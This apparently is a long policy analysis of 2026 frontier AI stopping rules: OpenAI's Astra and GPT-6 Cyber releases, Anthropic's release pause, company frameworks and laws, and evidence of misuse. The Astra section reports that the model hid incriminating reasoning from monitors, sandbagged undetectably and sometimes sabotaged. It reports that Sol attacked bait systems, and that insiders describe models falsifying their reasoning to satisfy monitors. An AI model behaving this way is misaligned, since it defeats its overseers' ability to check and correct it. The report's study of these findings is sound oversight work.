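On September 3, OpenAI released Astra, which it called its most capable broadly deployed model. At launch, the public version could do defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked more advanced uses such as writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers was the first to get access for advanced security work. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

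In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past the model within eight tries. Classifiers and account checks have to catch what the model lets through. OpenAI did not state a refusal rate that Astra had to reach before release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it passed.

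OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left the surrounding systems open to attack as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra did so in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

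OpenAI relied more heavily on monitoring for Astra, even though its system card showed that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI replied, fairly, that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall.

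### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI runs its vetted access through a programme called Daybreak, which began in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). In August, OpenAI split the programme into two tiers.

| Tier | Models | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | General models with safeguards adjusted for defenders | Code review, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches |
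| Daybreak Red | Models trained for cybersecurity | Researching flaws, confirming exploits, authorised test attacks |

Three days after the August 7 warning, OpenAI was offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders had been struggling with models that refused their requests. OpenAI argues that defenders have a brief advantage and should get strong models before attackers do. Anthropic had made a similar argument for Mythos Preview.

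On November 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, and rated it Critical too. It scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Astra had scored 42.4 percent. Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The model also found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated highly severe.

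At first, only selected Daybreak Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber, but OpenAI planned to extend access to the rest of that tier within weeks. At the same time, it expanded testing of Astra for defenders through Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI trains its Cyber models to refuse less often, so much of the protection has to come from choosing the right customers. The framework allows for this by listing trust in the people who get access as one possible safeguard. But an approved customer can lose control of an account, and outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview on its first day. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 1, which makes stolen passwords less useful but does not stop a dishonest employee.

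Vetted access is also a business for OpenAI. GPT-6 Cyber was its fourth cybersecurity model of the year, and in August the company had hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. Restricting the model suits OpenAI's sales plan. That doesn't make the safety case for the restriction wrong, but it means that keeping such a model from the general public costs the company less than withholding a chatbot would.

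### A pause, a set of conditions or a new rule

OpenAI responded to Astra crossing the threshold mainly by setting conditions on development and release. It added safeguards, suspended work that lacked them and kept the most dangerous abilities from the public. Development slowed but never stopped completely. The company restarted its largest training run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, and by the announcement it considered the safeguards good enough for release.

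The framework's halt therefore never visibly took effect. OpenAI could say that it did not need to halt because it had worked out the necessary protections before confirming the rating. The framework encourages companies to prepare this way, and preparing early is safer than waiting for certainty. But a less careful developer could use the same sequence to avoid a halt altogether. It could suspect for months that a model was Critical, continue the work under partial restrictions, and confirm the rating only once its safeguards were ready.

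OpenAI deserves credit for announcing its suspicion within a day. The written threshold probably helped, since it gave staff a specific level to test for and a reason to act before they were sure. OpenAI had no comparable threshold for GPT-2, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without any threshold for hacking.

Critics had grounds to doubt whether OpenAI would keep to its framework. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, just before Astra's results came in. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company then announced that it would change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI said it needed a broader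 approach because the framework did not fully cover the dangers of training and testing such models inside the company. The July break-in supports that argument. Still, rewriting a rule as soon as a model reaches it invites the suspicion that the rule had become inconvenient.

The rewrite came too late to affect Astra's release. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue, and said the company was still working on a framework to make this a rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. The reviews cover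 more of a model's life than the 2025 framework did, but OpenAI still judges its own evidence.

A firmer rule would start the halt when OpenAI can no longer rule out that a model has reached Critical, which for Astra was August 6. The halt would end when outside testers, working for a set number of hours, failed to get the public version to write an exploit for an unknown flaw in a well-defended system. OpenAI might have passed such a test by September 3, in which case the rule would have been a small burden.

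The framework also has no level above Critical. GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most hacking tasks but has the same rating, and any stronger successor will receive it too. OpenAI can keep requiring stronger safeguards, but it has not promised in the framework to stop at any higher level of hacking ability.

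## Anthropic's pause of general releases in November 2026

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 after judging its safeguards good enough, but Anthropic decided that autumn that the safeguards for its own next models were inadequate. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay on slowing AI development that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". Anthropic had pushed back some launches until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

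### Four separate steps

Amodei described three other steps in the same essay, and some news reports ran them together with the release pause.

| Step | What it applies to | Reason Amodei gave | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing general release | New frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | Until the classifiers improve |
| Limiting internal use | One frontier model | Further testing; stronger monitoring and controls | While that work went on |
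| Delaying pretraining, the initial stage of training | The next model | Better protection for the weights; better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Waiting before use in capabilities research | Each new model that advances the frontier | A first step towards a speed limit on AI improving itself | 14 days after training |

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) distinguished between the paused launches, the training delay and the 14-day wait. The Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) covered the training delay but not the release pause. In the Fortune article *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) called the training delay a pause in the model's release. CyberScoop merged the release pause, the limit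 on employees' use and the six weeks into one decision about one model.

As a result, a reader could easily miss that the six weeks apply only to pretraining and conclude that Anthropic had paused releases for that long. Amodei tied the end of the release pause to the classifiers, not to a date. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) could be misread in a similar way. Anthropic hopes to begin pretraining in January, and the model will need more training and testing before release.

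The steps also guard against different dangers. The release pause keeps outsiders from misusing a model, while the limit on internal use reduces what the model could do inside Anthropic without permission. The training delay gives the company time to make the weights harder to steal. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

### Which models Anthropic held back

Amodei did not name the models in the sentence announcing the pause. The model awaiting pretraining does not exist yet, so it cannot be one of those that were ready or nearly ready to launch. Six days before the essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. One was a "research" version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician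 had used to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. Models like these are the most likely candidates, although Anthropic may never have planned to sell every model its researchers use.

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on general release on November 9, three weeks before the essay. If the pause began after that date, Fable 5.2 was the last frontier model released before it. If the pause began earlier, Anthropic must have either made an exception for Fable 5.2 or thought its classifiers were adequate for that model. Both possibilities fit Amodei's wording, which concerns the protection that "more capable models" need.

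Anthropic kept selling Fable 5.2 after the announcement, so the pause held back new models without restricting or withdrawing an existing one. This is the least disruptive kind of pause because no customer loses a product they already use.

### Why a stronger model needs better classifiers

A classifier can be good enough for one model and inadequate for the next even if it catches the same share of harmful requests. A rough estimate of the harm that gets through is

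harm = (number of harmful requests) × (share the classifiers miss) × (average harm from each success).

Suppose people make 10,000 harmful requests a day and the classifiers miss 1 in 1,000, so that ten succeed. If a new model's help is ten times as damaging, the classifiers can miss only 1 in 10,000 to keep the total harm the same. In practice, attackers make this harder by rephrasing requests that fail and sharing jailbreaks that work.

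This reasoning explains how Anthropic could keep selling Fable 5.2 while holding back a stronger model. But it starts from the assumption that the current model's harm is acceptable. If a company had accepted too much harm at the start, every later standard would also allow too much.

### A safeguard standard without a stated level

Anthropic acted on a shortfall in its safeguards, as it had with Mythos Preview in April, rather than waiting for misuse as xAI did with Grok.

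Amodei's sentence includes some parts of a pause threshold. Anthropic measures how well its classifiers work, holds back general release if they fall short, and resumes when they improve. The sentence does not specify how good they must be, how the company tests them, or who decides that they have passed. "Improve" is also a weak condition if taken literally, since a classifier that goes from catching 90 percent of harmful requests to 91 percent has improved. Amodei presumably meant that the classifiers must reach the standard, but an outsider would need to know the standard to tell whether they had.

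Anthropic could base a pass mark on the kind of result it published for Fable 5, such as the number of hours testers spent without finding a universal jailbreak. Publishing this pass mark would give attackers little help, because the company could still keep the classifiers' design secret.

A workable standard would also limit how many harmless requests the classifiers block. Anthropic could reduce misses immediately by refusing every question about hacking or biology, but the model would then be much less useful to programmers and scientists. The classifier it added to Fable 5 in June had already flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic may therefore be waiting partly for classifiers accurate enough to protect the public without driving customers away. That aim is sensible, but it would make the length of the pause depend on how much inconvenience the company thinks customers will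 accept.

Outsiders can see whether Anthropic puts a new model on general release, but not which launches it rescheduled. They might also disagree with the company about whether a new model counts as "frontier". As Amodei worded it, the pause covers only general release, so Anthropic could still give vetted access of the kind it gave Project Glasswing's members.

People inside the company may be able to check more. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to evaluators from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. They could compare the classifiers' results with Anthropic's standard and tell the public whether the company had met it, but access alone would not let them stop a release.

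### Whether the safety framework required the pause

The duty to delay in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applies only to models past the threshold for automating AI research, so weak misuse classifiers alone would not trigger it. In one of the two situations the duty covers, Anthropic must also have a clear lead over competitors. That would be hard to show because, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

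The policy still requires ASL-3 safeguards against help with chemical or biological weapons. Releasing the models would have broken the policy if the classifiers fell short of that level, but this requirement would not have applied if they fell short only on hacking. Amodei referred to misuse in general, so it is unclear from his sentence which was the case.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the release pause as voluntary. He called Anthropic's actions first steps towards following the law he wants Congress to pass, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". Anthropic had made clear in April that it could pause even when its policy did not require it, and it appears to have done so here.

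In February, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and in November it paused anyway. This counts against the suspicion that it dropped the promise because it would never hold back a finished product. But a voluntary pause of a few weeks is an easy test, and a harder one would come if a rival started selling an equally strong model while Anthropic's classifiers were still below the company's own standard.

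### Held back from the public but used inside

The release pause does not stop Anthropic's staff from using the models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", a company spokesperson told Mills, adding that Anthropic's responsibility also covers training and its own use of models. Amodei's essay describes a limit on full internal use for only one model.

After the 14-day wait, Anthropic can use a model that is unavailable to the public to help make the next one more capable. A long release pause combined with a short wait could therefore widen the gap between the models the company has and those that outside researchers can examine. Mills reported that people in and around both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. If Anthropic's classifiers never caught up with its models, the November pause would have the same result,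 even if no one had chosen it.

Misuse classifiers also do little about some of the dangers that worried Mills's sources, who numbered more than two dozen. Some described models that hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. A classifier that catches a user asking for a computer worm will not necessarily catch a model that attacks a system while carrying out an innocent request. Anthropic could therefore meet its condition for resuming general releases and still have good reason to withhold a particular model.

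Anthropic has moved staff to work on both kinds of problem. According to Nolan, dozens of technical employees had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This makes it more credible that Anthropic will use the pause to work on safeguards, although the figures do not show how many of these people will work on the classifiers.

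### Responses to the other steps

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how much the training delay and the 14-day wait would slow the arrival of dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in their model, the six-week delay in pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its research in the meantime and can use what it learns when pretraining starts. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the setback.

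The forecasters expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Lifland welcomed the experiment as practice but wanted a longer wait.

None of these estimates measures the effect of the release pause. A model that Anthropic has trained and withheld already has its dangerous abilities, so the pause cannot delay their development. The pause's benefit depends on how long it keeps those abilities from people who would misuse them, which depends on when comparable models become available elsewhere.

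Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, also criticized the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the loss of human control. Even if all progress stopped for 14 days each time, humanity would gain only 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. His calculation shows how little a short wait can achieve if nobody uses the time to solve the underlying problem. He did not discuss whether Anthropic should withhold a model with weak classifiers, and the calculation does not help answer that question.

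*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objected to the strategy behind all the steps. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because customers and job candidates value them. Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, replied that Anthropic's lead also pushes rivals to develop powerful AI faster, and that its idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate". On this view, even a well-run release pause would do too little to make up for the race that produced the models.

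### Investors and rival companies

Anthropic's shares had begun trading on November 19. On the day of the essay they rose about 7 percent at the opening, Nolan reported, and closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45, according to Ortutay. Neither report separates the effect of the release pause from that of the training delay. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread over the weekend and may have affected the price. The rise suggests at most that the announcement did not frighten investors. It is little evidence of how they would respond to a pause that cut into sales for several quarters.

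Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Supporting new rules is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than holding back a model. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Mills that the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases, but that was six days before Amodei's essay and so was not a response to Anthropic's pause.

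A rival that wanted to follow Anthropic's example could copy the 14-day wait or the six-week training delay from Amodei's description alone. To copy the release pause, it would need to know how good Anthropic thinks a classifier must be before a more capable model goes on sale.

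## Stopping rules at other companies and in law

Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers fell short of its own unpublished standard. Other developers and several governments have put stopping rules in writing, so outsiders can compare what triggers each one, who applies it and how easily a company can avoid it.

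### The Seoul promise not to deploy

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to name the risks they would find intolerable and, according to a UK government press release, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep those risks below their thresholds. Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and the UK and Republic of Korea governments had added more organisations to the list of signatories by February 2025.

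The promise takes effect only after a company has set a threshold, found that a model would cross it and concluded that no safeguard is good enough. The company makes all three judgments itself. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. Shared thresholds would have replaced the ones companies set for themselves, but none of the laws described below uses one.

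### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, written before the 2026 revisions. Three of those frameworks show how differently companies have worded the promise they made in Seoul.

| Framework | Trigger | Action | Who decides | Way around the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | The model reaches a "critical capability level", for example in helping with cyberattacks | No outside release until the remaining risk is acceptable | An unnamed "governance function" | Rivals' models with weak safeguards count in favour of release |
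| Meta, February 2025 | High: significant help towards a catastrophic attack. Critical: the model alone makes one possible | High: no release. Critical: development stops | Senior leaders | A model is not Critical if something else gives the same help |
| xAI, December 2025 | Running the system would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophe | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily | xAI | The shutdown is optional |

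Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses two baselines. To decide whether a model has reached a critical level for misuse, the company compares it with a world without generative AI, so the level does not rise as rivals improve. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If a competitor already sold an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind's model would still have reached the critical level, but the company could release it on the grounds that it added little danger. OpenAI's framework allows a similar argument but requires the company to announce that it is using it, which Google DeepMind does not promise to do.

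The company may also skip its capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small group of trusted testers, if the governance function approves. The framework's governance section is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but no committee or officer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, called the section thin and criticised the company for relying on its own judgment.

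Google DeepMind may accept weaker safeguards if past data suggest that few people try to misuse models of a given ability, but it must have stronger ones if many do. After release, incidents may lead it to revise its case that the model is safe and send that case back for review. It does not promise to restrict the model in the meantime, and it does not set a number of incidents that would start a review.

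Meta's rule for a High model is the clearest of the three, because Meta must hold the model back until safeguards have lowered the risk. But its framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and "significant help" is as hard to measure there as in Anthropic's policy.

Only xAI set numerical limits for releasing a model. In its 2025 frameworks, Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. An outsider with the same questions could check both limits, but xAI did not explain how it chose them. If a model answered just under 1 in 20 such requests at random, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰).

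### The EU, California and New York

| Law | Threshold for stopping a release | Duty after serious harm | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The company sets its own, and must hold back a model whose risk it finds unacceptable | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; restrict or withdraw the model if the risk is no longer acceptable | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
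| California's SB 53 | The company describes its own; the law does not forbid any release | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including assessing and reducing "systemic risks". It identifies these models mainly by whether training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but this threshold doesn't determine when a developer must stop. A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. A company that signs the code must define measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what its models can do, and explain which levels it considers acceptable.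 If a model's risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary.

The EU therefore requires a stopping rule but lets each company choose where to stop. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

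Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the Act, it can evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, even if the developer has not decided that its own threshold has been crossed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework that includes its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if the company doesn't follow its framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable as long as the company keeps it there. But the company can change the framework whenever it likes, and even delete its stopping rule, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

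SB 53 also gives cautious companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" carries much less risk of a fine than a promise to stop at a stated test score. The law has still led some companies to cover more in writing. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which were not among the risks in its scaling policy when the company restricted Mythos Preview.

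New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Lawmakers agreed to drop the ban when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, and the final version, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law. California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar ban, SB 1047, in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that across states the strictest bills failed and those that became law mirrored what companies were already doing.

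The duties that follow misuse depend on how each law defines harm. California requires a report after a catastrophe, as its law defines the term, and after some cases of stolen weights or loss of control. The Grok images fall outside California's definition, but they might qualify as a serious incident in Europe, where the term can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

### The White House Accord

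On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is "morally binding", so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

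An auditor could make a company's existing stopping rule more credible by checking whether the company had followed it, but the auditor would need a standard to check against. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies must hire auditors by December 31, while minimum standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027.

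### Amodei's proposals for a power to block

In June 2026, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and argued that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high safety standards. He had supported the California and New York laws as transparency measures, but by then thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules.

Anthropic (2026) published the details in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*. Independent evaluators would assess four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. A government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

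- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer or forbid it from deploying more models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict a model already in use. An outsider could check the first three violations fairly easily. The fourth is the actual stopping rule, but Anthropic did not define "significant".

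Anthropic also suggested limits on the agency. One would bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk, and another would require it to go to court. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 that month based on its own evaluation and without a court order, which either limit would have prevented. But the first limit could also stop officials from acting on a danger that they had found and the evaluator had missed.

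Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the plan went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. That accusation is weaker for startups, because the rules would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

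OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The evaluator in that plan could not block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute said that policymakers would still have to define the thresholds and build the institutions to assess them.

In his November essay, Amodei extended the proposed power to training and to models used only inside a company. He wrote that government should be able to block either if it presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a "well-defined administrative process" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He also wanted a qualified agency to stop models that reached capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). He preferred this to a cap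 on computing power because it would reward companies for making their models safer. Parekh called the combination close to a "license to train".

Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide which AI models reach the market* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had not defined "unacceptable risk", and objected to making the government the final judge after its treatment of Anthropic that summer. The dispute over Fable 5 strongly supports the first point. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. Two weeks later, officials settled for much less. A hearing or an appeal would make such demands easier to contest, but a judge would still need a standard to apply.

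### What a legal duty adds

A law can bind companies that would never volunteer. Amodei argued in November, in a passage that Stanton quotes, that a single company operating unsafely could endanger the public even if most others operated safely. A law also brings penalties, a point Karpf (2026) made in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* about Anthropic's decision to let METR monitor it, which Amodei had compared to bank supervision. Bank examiners have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

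Legislation can let a body other than the developer decide whether a model may be sold. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan under which licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models. If a verifier judged a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. LawAI sees legislation as urgent because the powers the government has been using give the affected company no due process.

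Ordinary liability law can cover harms too small or too scattered for these catastrophe rules, and the lawsuits over Grok's images attempt to use it that way. Amodei wants liability law to continue alongside regulation, so that a company could not defend itself merely by showing that it had complied with an AI law. Mowshowitz quotes this passage with approval. Courts can award damages without a threshold set in advance, but usually only after someone has been hurt.

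Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause. A company cannot repeal a law, but legislators can. Tech Policy Press describes a federal draft that would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models for three years.

The laws and bills don't define how likely a disaster must be before a developer has to stop. California's definition of a catastrophe gives a number of casualties and a sum of money, and the federal FRONTIER Act would use the same figures to trigger emergency powers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay. Those figures measure how bad the event would be. One model might have a 1 in 10 chance of causing such an event in a year and another a 1 in 10,000 chance. A regulator deciding whether to block either one would have to choose the acceptable probability, because the definition doesn't set one.

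## What evidence of misuse can and cannot show

To apply a limit on the probability of disaster, a regulator or developer needs to know how much a particular model raises that probability. Four kinds of evidence are relevant: confirmed incidents, misuse rates from monitoring, successful jailbreaks, and trials of how much a model helps people. Developers and researchers published plenty of each in 2025 and 2026, but none of it measures the probability directly.

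### Confirmed incidents

A confirmed incident proves that somebody has used a model to do harm. In August 2025, Anthropic described an attacker who used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in health care and the emergency services. The attacker also had Claude analyse stolen financial records to set the ransoms, which ran from about $75,000 to more than $500,000, according to Particle News. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

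Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers many more cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. Hackers linked to Russian espionage used Claude to rebuild their malware whenever security software detected it, and targeted more than 20 organisations. An affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters took login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A group in Yemen had Claude write guidance software for a rocket, which apparently failed in a test firing.

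Anthropic warned that these cases were the most notable and novel it had found and "aren't typical misuse". The number of cases it publishes therefore depends on what its investigators look for and what they think is worth describing. Since November 2025, the company has identified weapons developers as a new category of misuser. Weapons developers may have started using Claude more, or Anthropic may have become better at finding them.

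An incident also doesn't establish how much the model contributed. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced on October 8, 2026 that the company had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns. Iranian operators used seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America but mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted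 Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

OpenAI placed the Russian campaign in Category 5 on its scale of how far such operations spread, the first it had disrupted at that level. It had placed another confirmed operation in Category 1 because most of the posts drew little or no engagement (OpenAI). A count of incidents would treat the two as equal. The category is a better measure of harm, but it describes the reach of the whole campaign, including work by people who never used ChatGPT.

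The ban had a benefit that a count would not measure. Because the operators used ChatGPT to update their bosses, OpenAI could expose campaigns not previously linked to Russia, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

A developer that hosts its model sees only part of an attacker's operation, because attackers may use different companies' models at different stages (OpenAI, 2026, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*). A government agency can see more of the damage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24, 2026 that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed falling costs to widely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted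 ones. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the agency thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). This doesn't contradict the later finding, which concerned AI-assisted attacks rather than attacks on newly discovered flaws. But a developer that had taken the lack of a rise in exploitation as a sign of safety would have had to reconsider within the month.

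The NCSC's finding would also be hard to use as a pause threshold. The agency can detect a national trend without knowing which model each attacker used, so it can't tell which developer ought to pause. A developer can connect misuse to its own model but doesn't know the national total.

### No misuse found in 10 million conversations

To estimate the rate of misuse, a developer needs the number of cases it caught, the number of conversations or accounts it checked, and the share of cases it missed. Published figures often leave out the last two. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of them had used AI to write malware and 6.5 percent had used it to move through a network after breaking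 in. These are shares of the accounts Anthropic caught, so malware will be overrepresented if its monitors detect malware more easily than other kinds of hacking.

The missed cases matter most when monitoring finds nothing. Suppose a developer monitors 10 million conversations with a 10 percent chance of catching each real case of misuse, and catches none. If there were N real cases, the probability of missing them all would be

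0.9ᴺ.

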